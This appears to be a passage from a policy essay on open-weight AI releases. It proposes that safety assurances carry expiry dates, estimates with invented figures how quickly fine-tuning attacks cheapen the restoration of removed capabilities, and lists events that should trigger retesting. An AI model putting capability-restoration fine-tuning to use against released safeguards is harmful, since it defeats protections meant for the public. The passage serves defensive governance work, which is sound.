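With invented figures of $1 million for *C* and $50,000 for *L*, it lasts about 26 months if the cost halves every six months, and about 52 months if the cost halves every year. Nobody has established the real rate, but it can be measured when the weights are open. The published file never changes, so if a team attacks it every six months with the latest methods, it can attribute any fall in cost to those methods, provided the team's skill and the prices it pays stay about the same.

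With an expiry date, hosting sites, customers and officials know when to stop relying on the old tests, and defenders know how long they have to prepare. If a supplier expects restoring the capability to be cheap in two years, software companies and laboratories have about that long to repair flaws and tighten their controls.

Some events should end an assurance early. The triggers for retesting in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* are mostly changes that the developer makes, such as new training data or a different form of release. After the weights are public, the important changes happen elsewhere. A supplier should also commit to testing again when:

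- someone publishes a fine-tuning method that substantially lowers the cost of restoring capabilities in similar models
- a useful collection of data on the missing subject becomes public
- new software lets the same model carry out longer tasks or use better tools
- outsiders report a score above the highest one the supplier reached
- a modified copy that appears to have the missing capability starts to circulate.

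Before release, while the supplier still wants something from the people it is trying to reassure, it should name the person or team responsible for watching for these events and set aside money for the new tests.
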